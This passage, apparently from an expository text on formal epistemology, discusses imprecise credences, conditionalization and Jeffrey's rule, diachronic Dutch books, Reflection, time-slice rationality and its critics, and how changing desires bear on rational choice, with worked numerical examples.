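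David Christensen, a philosopher who also rejects the view that preferences define credences, tries to repair the proof by adding the principle that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this principle doesn't require credences to be probabilities. Their function 1/(1 − P) − 2 puts propositions in the same order as P, so someone whose degrees of belief followed that function could satisfy the principle too.

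They recommend a more modest foundation, in which credence and utility are theoretical notions that grew out of everyday talk of confidence and desire. Psychologists have the job of finding out how well these notions describe us. We can judge whether people ought to maximise expected utility the way we judge claims in ethics, by weighing arguments and considering cases.

Preferences can still be used as evidence of credences. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, complains that decision theorists have confused measuring beliefs and desires with justifying claims about rational ones. Ramsey declined to work out all the details of his method, saying that to do so would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". A rough measurement can be useful if we know roughly how it goes wrong, but we can learn that only by comparing preferences with something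 else, such as what people say or what they have seen.

### Agents without exact credences

Many people have no exact credence that it will rain, even if we allow every kind of evidence about their state of mind. We can represent such a person at a given time by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. She is more confident of A than of B if every probability function in the set gives A a higher probability, and she prefers one option to another if every pair gives it a higher expected utility.

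Suppose the woman with the umbrella has Monday's utilities, and the set contains every credence in rain from 0.2 to 0.4. At 0.2, leaving the umbrella scores 8 and taking it scores 7.6. At 0.4, leaving it scores 6 and taking it scores 7.2. The pairs give different rankings, so she has no preference between the two acts. She isn't indifferent either. An indifferent person would take the umbrella if offered a reward worth 0.1 units for doing so. With the same offer, her pairs would still give different rankings, since at 0.2 leaving the umbrella would score 8 and taking it would score 7.7.

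A set of functions can hold more information than a range of numbers for each proposition. Her credence in rain in York and her credence in rain in Leeds might both range from 0.2 to 0.4, while every function in the set makes rain in York more probable than rain in Leeds. Each probability function must also stay paired with its own utility function, because combining functions from different pairs can break Jeffrey's rule, as combining Monday's utilities with Tuesday's credences did in the Saturday example. In the sister's visit example, utilities of 1 and −1 fit a credence of 0.5 but not one of 0.75.

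The two pairs in that case give the same ranking, so we can't tell from her preferences which one is right, though she may still have an exact credence. The pairs for the umbrella give different rankings, and we use them all because her opinion is unsettled. Such sets allow an agent to leave some options unranked, which Savage's conditions forbid. But the sets don't accommodate the usual choices in Allais's lottery, because no pair ranks both gamble 1 above gamble 2 and gamble 4 above gamble 3.

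Like a single pair, a set of pairs must be assigned to a particular time. The woman had no preference at seven. If she hears a forecast at eight that lets her rule out credences below 0.3, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility on every remaining pair, so she then prefers to take it.

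## What ties beliefs at one time to beliefs at another

A woman who hears a weather forecast has one set of credences before it and another after it. The probability axioms don't connect the two sets, but the rule of conditionalization does. Bayes' theorem, which people often confuse with this rule, relates credences that someone has at a single time.

### Bayes' theorem and conditionalization

On Monday evening, a commuter wonders whether her train on Wednesday will be late. Engineers are repairing the track overnight, and on Tuesday morning she will learn whether the work has overrun. These are her credences on Monday in the four possible combinations:

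| | Work overruns | Work finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Train late | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Train punctual | 0.1 | 0.3 |

She therefore has a credence of 0.5 in an overrun and 0.6 in a late train. As long as P(E) is above 0, we can define her credence in A given E as

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Her credence in a late train is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 given an overrun, and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 given that the work finishes. If we swap A and E in the definition, we get P(A and E) = P(E | A)P(A). Putting this into the first formula yields Bayes' theorem:

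P(A | E) = P(E | A)P(A) / P(E).

Her credence in an overrun given a late train is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so the theorem gives (2/3 × 0.6)/0.5 = 0.8 again, and all these numbers are her credences on Monday.

Conditionalization connects Monday with Tuesday. If she learns on Tuesday that the work has overrun, and learns nothing else, the rule is

P_Tuesday(late) = P_Monday(late | overrun) = 0.8.

Jennifer Carr, in *Don't Stop Believing*, describes two effects of this rule. The commuter gives credence 0 to every possibility her evidence rules out, and she scales up the rest without changing their proportions, so 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0.2.

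Suppose instead that her credence in a late train is still 0.6 after she learns of the overrun. Her credences on Tuesday are then 0.6 for an overrun with a late train, 0.4 for an overrun with a punctual train, and 0 for the other two combinations. These obey all the axioms. Bayes' theorem holds on Tuesday too, because (1 × 0.6)/1 = 0.6. But she has broken the rule of conditionalization, which we can see only by comparing the two days. On Monday she thought an overrun would make a late train more likely, yet learning of one didn't change her credence in a late train.

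### Uncertain evidence

Conditionalization applies when someone becomes certain of her evidence. But the commuter might only overhear a muffled announcement, which raises her credence in an overrun from 0.5 to 0.7. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If exactly one of E₁ to Eₙ is true, then

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁)P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | Eₙ)P_new(Eₙ).

Her new credence in a late train should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.68. If the announcement had made her certain of an overrun, Jeffrey's rule would have given 0.8, the same as conditionalization.

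The calculation assumes that the announcement affects her credence in a late train only by affecting her credence in an overrun, so the conditional credences stay at 0.8 and 0.4. They might change if she also heard something about a shortage of drivers. The rule also does not explain why a muffled announcement should move her credence in an overrun to 0.7 rather than 0.6.

The philosopher Brian Hedden points out in *Time-Slice Rationality* that almost any change of mind fits Jeffrey's rule if we divide the possibilities finely enough. For example, the commuter learned of the overrun but kept her credence in a late train at 0.6. If we treat the four combinations in the table as E₁ to E₄, and say that her experience directly changed her credences in them to 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, the rule also gives a late train 0.6. To criticise her with Jeffrey's rule, we need some independent idea of what she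 learned.

### A Dutch book across two days

The best-known argument for conditionalization extends the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, to bets made at different times. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits the proof to Lewis and notes that Paul Teller publicised it in 1973.

Suppose the commuter's policy is to have a credence of 0.6 in a late train if she learns of an overrun, and a bookmaker knows this. On Monday he sells her two bets, with stakes in pounds:

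- For 0.80, she buys a conditional bet on a late train. It pays 1 if the work overruns and the train is late, and nothing if the work overruns and the train is punctual. If the work finishes, he refunds her 0.80.
- For 0.10, she buys a bet that pays 0.20 if the work overruns.

Both prices are fair by her Monday credences. On the first bet, she has a credence of 0.4 in gaining 0.20 and 0.1 in losing 0.80, so her expected gain is 0. On the second, she gives equal credence to gaining and losing 0.10. The conditional bet is equivalent to two ordinary bets costing 0.40 each. One pays 1 if the work overruns and the train is late, and the other pays 0.80 if the work finishes.

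If the work overruns, the conditional bet becomes a simple bet that pays 1 if the train is late. On Tuesday the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 0.60. Her credence is now 0.6, so she considers this a fair price and sells.

| | Work overruns | Work finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the conditional bet | −0.80 | 0, after the refund |
| Selling it back on Tuesday | +0.60 | No sale |
| Bet on an overrun | +0.10 | −0.10 |
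| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 10 pence whatever happens. If her policy had been to move to 0.8, she would have sold the bet for what she paid, and these trades would not have guaranteed a loss. If it had been to move above 0.8, the bookmaker could have bought the conditional bet from her on Monday and sold it back to her for more on Tuesday. He would still have sold her a bet on an overrun, so she would have lost money even if the work finished. In general, on a bet that pays 1, her sure loss is P(E) times the gap between her conditional credence and the credence she plans to adopt. Here that is 0.5 × 0.2.

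Someone who bets on A on Monday and against A on Tuesday can also end up with a guaranteed loss, but a bookmaker can't plan that loss if her change of mind is unpredictable. Lewis's bookmaker can plan all the bets on Monday because he knows the commuter's policy. The argument therefore works against people who follow a different rule, but not against people who follow no rule.

A second argument concerns accuracy instead of money. We can measure the error of a credence by the square of its distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false. By the commuter's Monday credences conditional on the work overrunning, adopting a credence of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20, while adopting 0.8 has an expected error of 0.16, the lowest possible. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy, by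 a person's own credences, of all the ways of responding to evidence that she could plan in advance.

Easwaran and Stern note in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* that this result only requires a person to *plan* to conditionalize. If the commuter has a plan on Monday but ignores it on Tuesday, we need another argument to show that she has gone wrong. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later argued for a requirement that covers both days, by considering the total accuracy of her credences across Monday and Tuesday.

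### Two days compared with two people

Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, describes a bookmaker who approaches a husband and wife separately. The husband's credence in rain is 0.25, so he stakes $3 against the bookmaker's $1 that it will stay dry. His wife's credence is 0.5, so she stakes $2 against $2 that it will rain. If it rains, he loses $3 and she wins $2. If it stays dry, he wins $1 and she loses $2. The couple lose a dollar either way, but we wouldn't conclude that married people are rationally required to agree about the weather. Christensen argues that the commuter's sure loss likewise doesn't show that her credences on Monday and Tuesday have to be coherent with each other.

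Darrell Rowbottom replied that it *would* be irrational for a couple to keep losing money from a joint account when they could easily talk to each other first. He said he consults his wife before making a large investment.

Easwaran and Stern think both are partly right. In their view, people are under rational pressure to make their credences fit together when they share an aim and can coordinate. Suppose the couple are buying food for that evening. If the wife expects sun and buys a picnic while the husband expects rain and buys a roast, they have wasted money whatever the weather. But a congressman and a billionaire donor may want the same party to win and be legally barred from coordinating. In that case, neither is irrational if their efforts conflict.

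One person at different times usually meets both conditions, because she cares about many of the same things from day to day and can coordinate through memory and intention. Easwaran and Stern mention Saul as an exception, since his values changed on the road to Damascus and he might have seen his earlier self as a competitor. Another exception is someone who drank too much and can't remember last night, because she can't coordinate with the person she was then. Easwaran and Stern conclude that conditionalization is often, but not always, rationally required.

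Hedden compares the commuter's position with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither confessed. Suppose the bookmaker pays her an extra penny for each deal she accepts, and will offer to buy a bet from her on Tuesday whether or not she bets on Monday. On each day, accepting is better by her credences that day, whatever she does on the other day. But on both days she would agree that accepting nothing is better than accepting everything. We don't infer from the prisoners' bad outcome that either is irrational. Hedden says we can infer this about the commuter only if we already assume that one person at two times is relevantly different from two people.

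These replies show that a sure loss is not enough to establish irrationality. But the commuter also ignored news that she had considered relevant the day before, and nothing in the shopping example corresponds to that.

### Trusting a later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a Dutch book of the same kind to defend a principle about a person's present opinion of her future credences. He called it Reflection:

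P_now(A | P_later(A) = n) = n.

Suppose an envelope on your desk contains your blood test results, and someone tells you that you will be optimistic about your health after reading them, whatever they are. It seems you should be optimistic already. Reflection also implies that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each is. If the commuter plans to conditionalize, her credence on Tuesday will be either 0.8 or 0.4, and she thinks these equally likely. The average is 0.6, which is her credence on Monday.

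If she plans to stay at 0.6 when she hears of an overrun, she violates Reflection. She knows on Monday that her credence on Tuesday will be 0.6 only if the work overruns, so her Monday credence in a late train, given that her Tuesday credence will be 0.6, is 0.8. The bookmaker can make the same profit as before by replacing "the work overruns" in his bets with "your credence on Tuesday will be 0.6".

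Hedden gives two counterexamples. In the first, you expect to go drinking tonight and to overestimate, while drunk, how safely you can drive. You shouldn't adopt that confidence now. In the second, you are eating cereal for breakfast and expect that in ten years you will have no idea what you ate today. That gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating cereal.

The Dutch book argument for Reflection applies to both cases. In the drinking case, a bookmaker could exploit the difference between your sober and drunken opinions, but the drunken opinion is the mistaken one, and becoming more confident this afternoon in your driving would only make things worse. *Diachronic Dutch Books* asks whether we should therefore distrust every Dutch book argument that uses bets at different times, including Lewis's. Briggs thinks a test based on suppositions can separate the good arguments from the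 bad, but critics dispute this.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter standard. An agent is incoherent only if she would accept bets that lose however we interpret the sentences they are about. Bets on "it will rain" and "it won't rain" can meet this standard, because they guarantee a loss even if we take "rain" to mean snow. For someone who violates Reflection, the loss depends on what "your credence on Tuesday will be 0.6" means, because that credence also determines which bets she accepts then. By this standard, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds, the argument for Reflection fails, and whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds remains an open question.

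Several philosophers have restricted Reflection to cases in which you don't expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence, which avoids both counterexamples. But with this restriction, it is less clear why the principle should single out your own later credences, since a well-informed stranger's credences also deserve your trust.

### The case for judging each moment separately

Hedden draws a radical conclusion, which he calls time-slice rationality. (A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment.) On this view, the attitudes you ought to have now do not directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. Your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should also affect what you believe in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes do. Sarah Moss, whom Carr quotes, sympathises with this approach and recommends understanding conditionalization as a rule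 about a single time.

Hedden discusses an example that seems to count against the view. Fickle Frank is a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a dozen physicists at a conference who each favour a different interpretation do not. Hedden thinks this is because of their evidence, rather than because Frank is required to agree with his earlier self. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, while Frank's evidence has stayed the same all day.

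One argument for the view is that being rational means thinking sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present state of mind. Something you once knew but have entirely forgotten can't guide you now, any more than something you never knew. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case that shows how conditionalization conflicts with this. The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel there by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, when you arrive they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of traveling through the mountains.

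Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you can see them, so you are certain of your route. When you arrive, you remember the mountains, but you would have the same memories if you had gone by sea. It seems your credence that you went by the mountains should fall to 0.5. But you haven't learned anything new about your route, so conditionalization would keep you certain.

The case depends on magic, but ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. Conditionalization makes no allowance for losing evidence, so if you are certain today that you had cereal for breakfast, it requires you to stay certain for the rest of your life, even after you have forgotten that morning.

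Hedden's other argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A teletransporter in New York scans and destroys the body of a woman he calls Pre, and at the same moment creates two exact duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Suppose Lefty now reads a newspaper. Conditionalization ties her new credences to Pre's old ones only if she is Pre, so we would have to solve the puzzle to know whether the rule applies to her. Hedden thinks we can tell what she ought to believe without solving it, because we know what evidence she has.

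A defender of conditionalization could replace identity with psychological continuity, the connections of memory and character that both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and that it is hard to see how Pre's credences could constrain Lefty's only to a degree. He also asks why continuity should matter, since what we ought to believe depends on evidence.

### Hedden's substitutes

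Hedden still has to explain what is wrong with Frank. He does so by adopting the Uniqueness Thesis, on which a body of evidence permits only one rational state of belief, and replacing conditionalization with a rule about one time. Let P be the single rational prior, the credence function that it would be rational to have before any evidence. If your total evidence at t is E, then for every proposition A,

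P_t(A) = P(A | E).

This resembles Williamson's evidential probability, except that Williamson doesn't rely on uniqueness. Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch, so at least one of his opinions is irrational.

If evidence only accumulates, the rule leads to the same credences as conditionalization. Suppose the commuter has evidence F on Monday and also learns E on Tuesday. Her credences should be P(A | F) on Monday and P(A | F and E) on Tuesday, and we get the second by conditionalizing the first on E. The results differ when an agent loses evidence. In Shangri La, your evidence includes an apparent memory of the mountains, but you would have that memory whichever route you took, so your credence that you came by the mountains should return to the 0.5 that the coin toss justifies.

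The rule also helps when new evidence undermines old evidence. Suppose you see a red jellybean, conditionalize on the proposition that it is red, and then learn that you are colour-blind. Jonathan Weisberg showed that conditionalizing on this news can leave you as confident as before that the jellybean is red. On Hedden's view, "the jellybean is red" is no longer part of your evidence.

Many people will doubt that there is only one rational prior. Simplicity and explanatory power both count in favour of a theory, and there may be no single correct way to weigh them. Hedden suggests that if several weightings are equally good, you should have all the corresponding probability functions at once, as a set, rather than choose one. For those who reject uniqueness altogether, he mentions the alternative view that at each moment you ought not to be *disposed* to abandon your credences without new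 evidence. He concedes that people don't always act on their dispositions, so this might permit some wild swings in credence.

In place of Reflection he proposes a principle of deference to experts:

P_you(A | X is an expert with credence n in A) = n.

An expert here is anyone who has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. You needn't defer to your drunk self tonight, who won't evaluate the evidence rationally, or to your forgetful self in ten years, who won't have strictly more evidence than you have now. The principle applies equally to a weather forecaster, and to your earlier self if you have since forgotten what you knew. Pre can defer to Lefty without deciding whether she will be Lefty.

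You can't match the credences of two experts who disagree, say at 0.5 and 0.75. Hedden argues that you could never be rationally certain of such a disagreement. Each expert has all your evidence, so if you were certain, each would know the other's credence, would know that the other knew this, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior can't disagree in those circumstances, and uniqueness gives all rational people the same prior. Hedden's more general defence of the principle assumes that you are certain which prior is the rational one. He admits that this is very strong, but notes that the restricted version of Reflection needs a similar assumption.

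### Discarded evidence

Suppose a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He then unintentionally forgets the study completely and remains as confident as before. Carr calls this a standard example of irrationality, but under time-slice rationality there is nothing wrong with his belief afterwards, since the study is no longer part of his evidence.

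Hedden accepts that result. He compares someone whose bias made him forget a piece of evidence with someone whose bias kept him away from the conference where he would have heard it. If neither has reason to suspect this, Hedden thinks both believe what their evidence supports. He regards losing the evidence as a misfortune, like not being omniscient, but he still counts someone as irrational for continuing to have the bias or for ignoring evidence he still has.

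Carr replies that failing to keep evidence differs from never having come across it, because the failure depends on the person rather than her surroundings. If we built a robot to gather information, we would want it to keep what it found. Carr also describes an agent whose beliefs all change at random every minute but always fit together and match her current experiences. Asked where she is from, she answers Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. Even if we don't call her irrational, she is doing worse than someone with stable beliefs, and we can see this only by comparing her beliefs at different times. For Carr, that is enough to establish a diachronic norm. Nobody always meets this norm, but nobody believes every consequence of their beliefs either, and we still treat doing so as an ideal.

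Here the disagreement is partly verbal, since both philosophers agree that forgetting makes us worse off. Carr also doesn't insist on conditionalization. She considers a device that would replace your credences on some topic with those of a better-informed friend, though you would lose a few things that only you knew. Using it violates conditionalization but raises your expected accuracy, and she leaves open whether a less demanding rule should allow it.

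Carr has another argument, for people who accept a view like Lewis's account of Karl. If someone's credences are whichever ones make best sense of her behaviour at a given time, they may be bound to be coherent at that time. They could then be incoherent only across different times, so without diachronic norms there would be no incoherence to criticise.

### Reasoning takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that there can be diachronic norms even if your present state of mind settles what you ought to believe now. He compares Hedden's reasoning with Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because at any instant it occupies only one place, but motion happens over an interval. Similarly, it takes a stretch of time to break a policeman's order not to move, and Podgorski thinks the same is true of some requirements on reasoning.

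Podgorski illustrates this with Minnie, a compulsive liar who promises to come to his party. She is superstitious and keeps only the promises she makes on the thirteenth of the month, and today is the thirteenth. He starts to reason from these facts to the conclusion that she will come, but just as he reaches it, he forgets the date. His evidence now supports the opposite conclusion, since all he has left is a liar's promise. Podgorski argues that it is still rational for him to form the belief that she will come, because to form the opposite belief he would have had to ignore good evidence while he still had it.

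In another of his cases, lightning strikes a woman halfway through a piece of reasoning, and she forgets her evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning puts a second woman's brain into the state the first would have been in next, and she goes on to reach the conclusion. If we join the first woman's mental states before the strike to the second woman's after it, we get the same sequence as in someone who reasoned well from start to finish. But neither woman formed a belief in response to her evidence. A norm that applies to isolated moments can't capture this difference. Conditionalization can't either, because a person could satisfy it by having lightning rearrange her credences in the right way.

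If diachronic norms govern causal processes in this way, they apply whether or not Lefty is Pre, because Pre's states of mind caused Lefty's. Podgorski's proposal thus avoids the puzzle about identity, though he doesn't offer a formula to replace conditionalization.

He also questions Hedden's explanation of what is wrong with Frank. If a person's evidence depends on what she believes or knows, then wild changes in her beliefs may change her evidence too, and uniqueness won't rule them out. If her evidence consists only of her present experiences, it is too limited to justify most of what she believes. Hedden needs an account of evidence between these extremes.

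### Whether the substitutes work

Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, grants the arguments for time-slice rationality and asks whether anyone has found a good substitute for conditionalization. She argues that Hedden's rule fails when memory conflicts with present experience. Suppose a bird looks blue to you, and a moment later it doesn't. If you remember how it first looked, your total evidence may include both "the bird is blue" and "the bird is not blue", and a credence given a contradiction is undefined.

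The contradiction disappears if your evidence is only that the bird *looked* blue at one time and not at another, or if only truths count as evidence. Cassell objects that Hedden meant his rule to work with almost any theory of evidence, which neither solution allows. This is a serious objection only for someone who shares Hedden's aim.

Meacham had proposed a different substitute, which uses your present beliefs about what your earlier credences were. When you learn E, your new credence in A should be an average of the credences in A given E that you might have had before, each weighted by how likely you think you are to have had it. Suppose the commuter learns of the overrun on Tuesday but can't remember exactly what she thought on Monday. She has a credence of 0.75 that her credence in a late train given an overrun was 0.8, and a credence of 0.25 that it was 0.6. Her new credence in a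 late train should be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Cassell points out that people often have no opinion about their past credences, in which case Meacham's rule gives no answer. People can also be certain about their past credences but wrong. If the commuter is sure her conditional credence on Monday was 0.6 when it was really 0.8, Meacham's rule gives 0.6 and conditionalization gives 0.8.

Her own proposal keeps Hedden's single rational prior but weights conflicting evidence by how reliable you now think its sources were. If you are three times as confident that your first look at the bird was the more reliable one as you are that your second was, "blue" gets 0.75 and "not blue" gets 0.25. You then combine these as in Jeffrey's rule, so if the rational prior gives "it's a kingfisher" 0.4 given that the bird is blue, and 0 given that it isn't, your credence in a kingfisher should be 0.4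 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.3. This removes the contradiction, but it won't help anyone who doubts that there is a single rational prior.

### What a date on a credence implies

Time-slice rationality doesn't follow from writing credences as P_Monday and P_Tuesday. An astronomer who records a planet's position each night can still hold that a law connects one night's position with the next. Conditionalization can't be stated without referring to two times, and Carr and Podgorski can use the same notation as Hedden.

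The subjective reading of probability does not favour Hedden's view either. His explanation of Frank's mistake relies on uniqueness, which subjectivists such as de Finetti reject. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.8 that the train will be late, and the commuter switches from one to the other between nine and ten o'clock without getting any new evidence. Each credence is permissible, so a subjectivist needs a diachronic norm, or a rule against being disposed to make such changes, to fault the switch. Otherwise she has to say that neither the commuter nor Frank has done anything irrational.

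## What happens when desires change

An agent's utilities, like her credences, can change from one day to the next. Some of these changes result from new beliefs. For example, a commuter who hears that no trains are running no longer wants to reach the station by eight. Others are changes in more basic desires, as when someone who has always wanted to live abroad finds that she would now rather stay near her parents. Conditionalization extends naturally to the first kind of change, but philosophers have no equally accepted rule for the second.

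### Desires that follow beliefs

Suppose a woman thinks sun and rain are equally likely on Saturday. On Jeffrey's scale, where a tautology has utility 0, sun is worth 1 to her and rain −1. When she becomes certain of sun, its utility falls to 0, though she likes sun as much as ever. To show what has stayed the same, Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, uses conditional utility, which measures how much she would welcome A on the supposition that B is true:

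U(A given B) = U(A and B) − U(B).

She may also have a picnic on Saturday, and her credence that she will is 0.5 whatever the weather. Her utilities are 2 for a sunny picnic, 0 for sun without a picnic, −1.5 for a rainy picnic, and −0.5 for rain without a picnic. The picnic's conditional utility given sun is the utility of a sunny picnic minus the utility of sun, which is 2 − 1 = 1. Bradley's rule for desires mirrors conditionalization. If she learns B and nothing more, her new utility for A should equal her old utility for A given B. Once she is certain of sun, the picnic's utility should rise from 0.25 to 1.

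If a forecast raises her credence in sun only to 0.8, Bradley lowers the utilities of both sun and rain by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which keeps the tautology's utility at 0.

| | Credence in sun 0.5 | Credence in sun 0.8 | Credence in sun 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of sun | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Utility of rain | −1 | −1.6 | (ruled out) |
| Utility of the picnic | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Utility of the picnic given sun | 1 | 1 | 1 |

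The gap between sun and rain is 2 as long as both are possible, and the bottom row never changes. She wants the picnic more only because she is more confident that it will be sunny.

A new belief can also change what someone expects to come with the thing she wants. The woman with the umbrella, for example, came to think that a soaking would probably make her ill. In one of Bradley's examples, he finds a lunch invitation much more attractive when he is sure his friend will serve pizza, which he likes, rather than lasagne, which he can barely stomach.

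A conditional utility is a present attitude and does not predict a later one. Before a dinner party, a guest may prefer to bring white wine if the host is serving fish and red if the host is serving meat. If she phones and hears that it's fish, she should now simply prefer white. But people sometimes learn things in ways that affect more than their beliefs. Bradley mentions finding out what heavy drinking does by drinking heavily, and finding out that there is a snake in the house by standing on it. If the guest's conditional utilities have changed, either she has learned more than we thought or something other than information has altered her desires.

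Some writers, including Jeffrey and Joyce, define the utility of A given B as U(A and B), whereas Bradley subtracts U(B) from this. The two definitions rank options the same way on any one supposition, but Bradley's better isolates a change of desire. Suppose a woman decides to get fit, and her utility for walking to work rises from 1 to 3, while her utility for walking and phoning her mother on the way rises from 2 to 4. On Bradley's definition, the call has utility 1 given the walk both before and after, so only her attitude to walking has changed. On the other definition, the conditional utility of the call has doubled.

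Wolfgang Spohn and Ethan Bolker posed a puzzle to Jeffrey about certainty and action. Suppose a woman wants to go swimming, decides to go, and is certain that she will. Swimming now has a utility of 0, the same as a tautology, so she seems indifferent to what she has decided to do. Bradley replies that the puzzle confuses her state of mind before the decision with her state of mind after it. She preferred swimming when she was making up her mind, and swimming stopped being welcome news only because she had settled on it. If she remains slightly unsure, we can still see the preference. Suppose swimming had a utility of 1 and staying in had a utility of −1 when she gave each a credence of 0.5. Raising her credence in swimming to 0.9 changes the utilities to 0.2 and −1.8, which still differ by 2.

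### Coming to want different things

Bradley sets aside changes of taste, which Pettigrew discusses in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band because she valued the emotional side of life above everything else. Recently she lost that desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. Now friends ask her to join their new band on the same day that a university offers her a place to study physics. We can't check her change of heart against her old conditional utilities, because it didn't come from learning something.

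Pettigrew explains why desires need different treatment from beliefs. Someone choosing for a group can use her own credences, provided she has taken account of what the others think, because they all want accurate credences. But the others could reasonably complain if she used only her own utilities. The same goes for one person at different times. On the subjective reading, there is no fact that Blandine's earlier love of music got right and her current love of physics gets wrong.

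We could require people to keep their basic desires until they have a reason to change them, but it is hard to say what such a reason would be if it isn't new information. Hedden argues for time-slice rationality only about beliefs and leaves preferences for later work. His substitute for conditionalization relies on a single rational prior, and subjectivists about desire deny that there is a single rational utility function that could play the same role.

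### A fixed formula that leads to reversals

A person's desires on different days can conflict even if she always values delayed rewards according to the same formula. Suppose she values a reward in full if she can have it today, and at half after any delay. She can choose between 10 units on day 10 and 15 units on day 11. The table compares her with a person who multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay.

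| Formula | Day of judgement | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every delayed reward | Day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Halve every delayed reward | Day 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Multiply by 0.9 per day | Day 0 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Multiply by 0.9 per day | Day 10 | 10 | 13.5 |

With the halving formula, she prefers the larger reward on day 0 and the smaller one on day 10, because the first day of waiting halves a reward's value and later days don't reduce it further. With the daily factor, each day that passes increases both values in the same proportion, so the larger reward is always worth 1.35 times as much as the smaller, and she always prefers it. Impatience alone doesn't cause a reversal. A person with a daily factor of 0.6 is much more impatient, but she prefers the smaller reward on every day from day 0 to day 10.

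The formula is the same on both days, but the utility functions differ. U_0 ranks "15 on day 11" above "10 on day 10", and U_10 ranks them the other way round. She knew all along what the rewards were and when they would come, so new information about them doesn't explain the difference.

A trader could profit from her. Suppose she starts with a claim to the smaller reward. On day 0 she will pay 1 unit to exchange it for a claim to the larger one, and on day 10 she will pay another unit to swap back. She then has her original claim and has lost 2 units. Her loss resembles that of the commuter who sold her bet back too cheaply. But each exchange served the desires she had when she made it, so calling her irrational requires a view about which day's desires should govern her choices.

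### Acting on present desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes the present-aim theory from the view that we should pursue our own long-term interests. According to the present-aim theory, what someone has most reason to do depends on what she wants at the time of acting. In its simplest, "instrumental" version, she should do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, not counting those derived from other desires. So on day 0 the woman with the halving formula should commit herself to the larger reward if she can, and on day 10 she should take the smaller one if she still has the choice.

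The "deliberative" version replaces her actual desires with those she would have at that moment if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit defends a "critical" version, which also allows that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. He imagines someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future, knowing they won't enjoy it or gain anything from it. If this desire survives clear thinking, the first two versions count it as a reason for acting, while the critical version can dismiss it.

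The subjective reading fits the instrumental version well but doesn't require it, since a person can use U_t to describe present desires and still think that other desires count.

A person can have desires now about how satisfied they will be later. In Pettigrew's example, a pension scheme offers Erik a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, for an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't by then. If he wants his older self to enjoy life, the trip has little utility for him today, and he has no reason to buy it. If he doesn't care about his older self, the instrumental version gives no grounds for criticising him for that.

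The rival self-interest theory requires equal concern for all parts of one's future. Parfit rejects this requirement, arguing that one of our reasons to care about our future selves is psychological connectedness, the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and at another. These links are much weaker over forty years than over a day, so it need not be irrational to care less about the distant future. This argument doesn't help the woman with the halving formula, because we are hardly more connected to ourselves tomorrow than to ourselves next month. Parfit also thinks that a boy who takes up smoking, barely caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, may be acting immorally rather than irrationally. He holds that it is wrong to impose the risk of a premature and painful death on anyone, including one's future self.

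We might instead defer to the desires people will have after they choose, but two of Pettigrew's cases show why that often gives no usable answer. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Deborah is deciding whether to conceive now or wait three months. If she conceives now, a virus she is carrying will give her child a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, and if she waits there will be no risk. She will probably love whichever child she has so much that she prefers having that child to having had any other. She can therefore expect to be glad of either decision, but that hardly shows that it would be all right not to wait.

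### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

People who foresee a change in their desires sometimes try to prevent their later selves from acting on the new ones. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. When the singing starts, he begs to be released, but they keep rowing.

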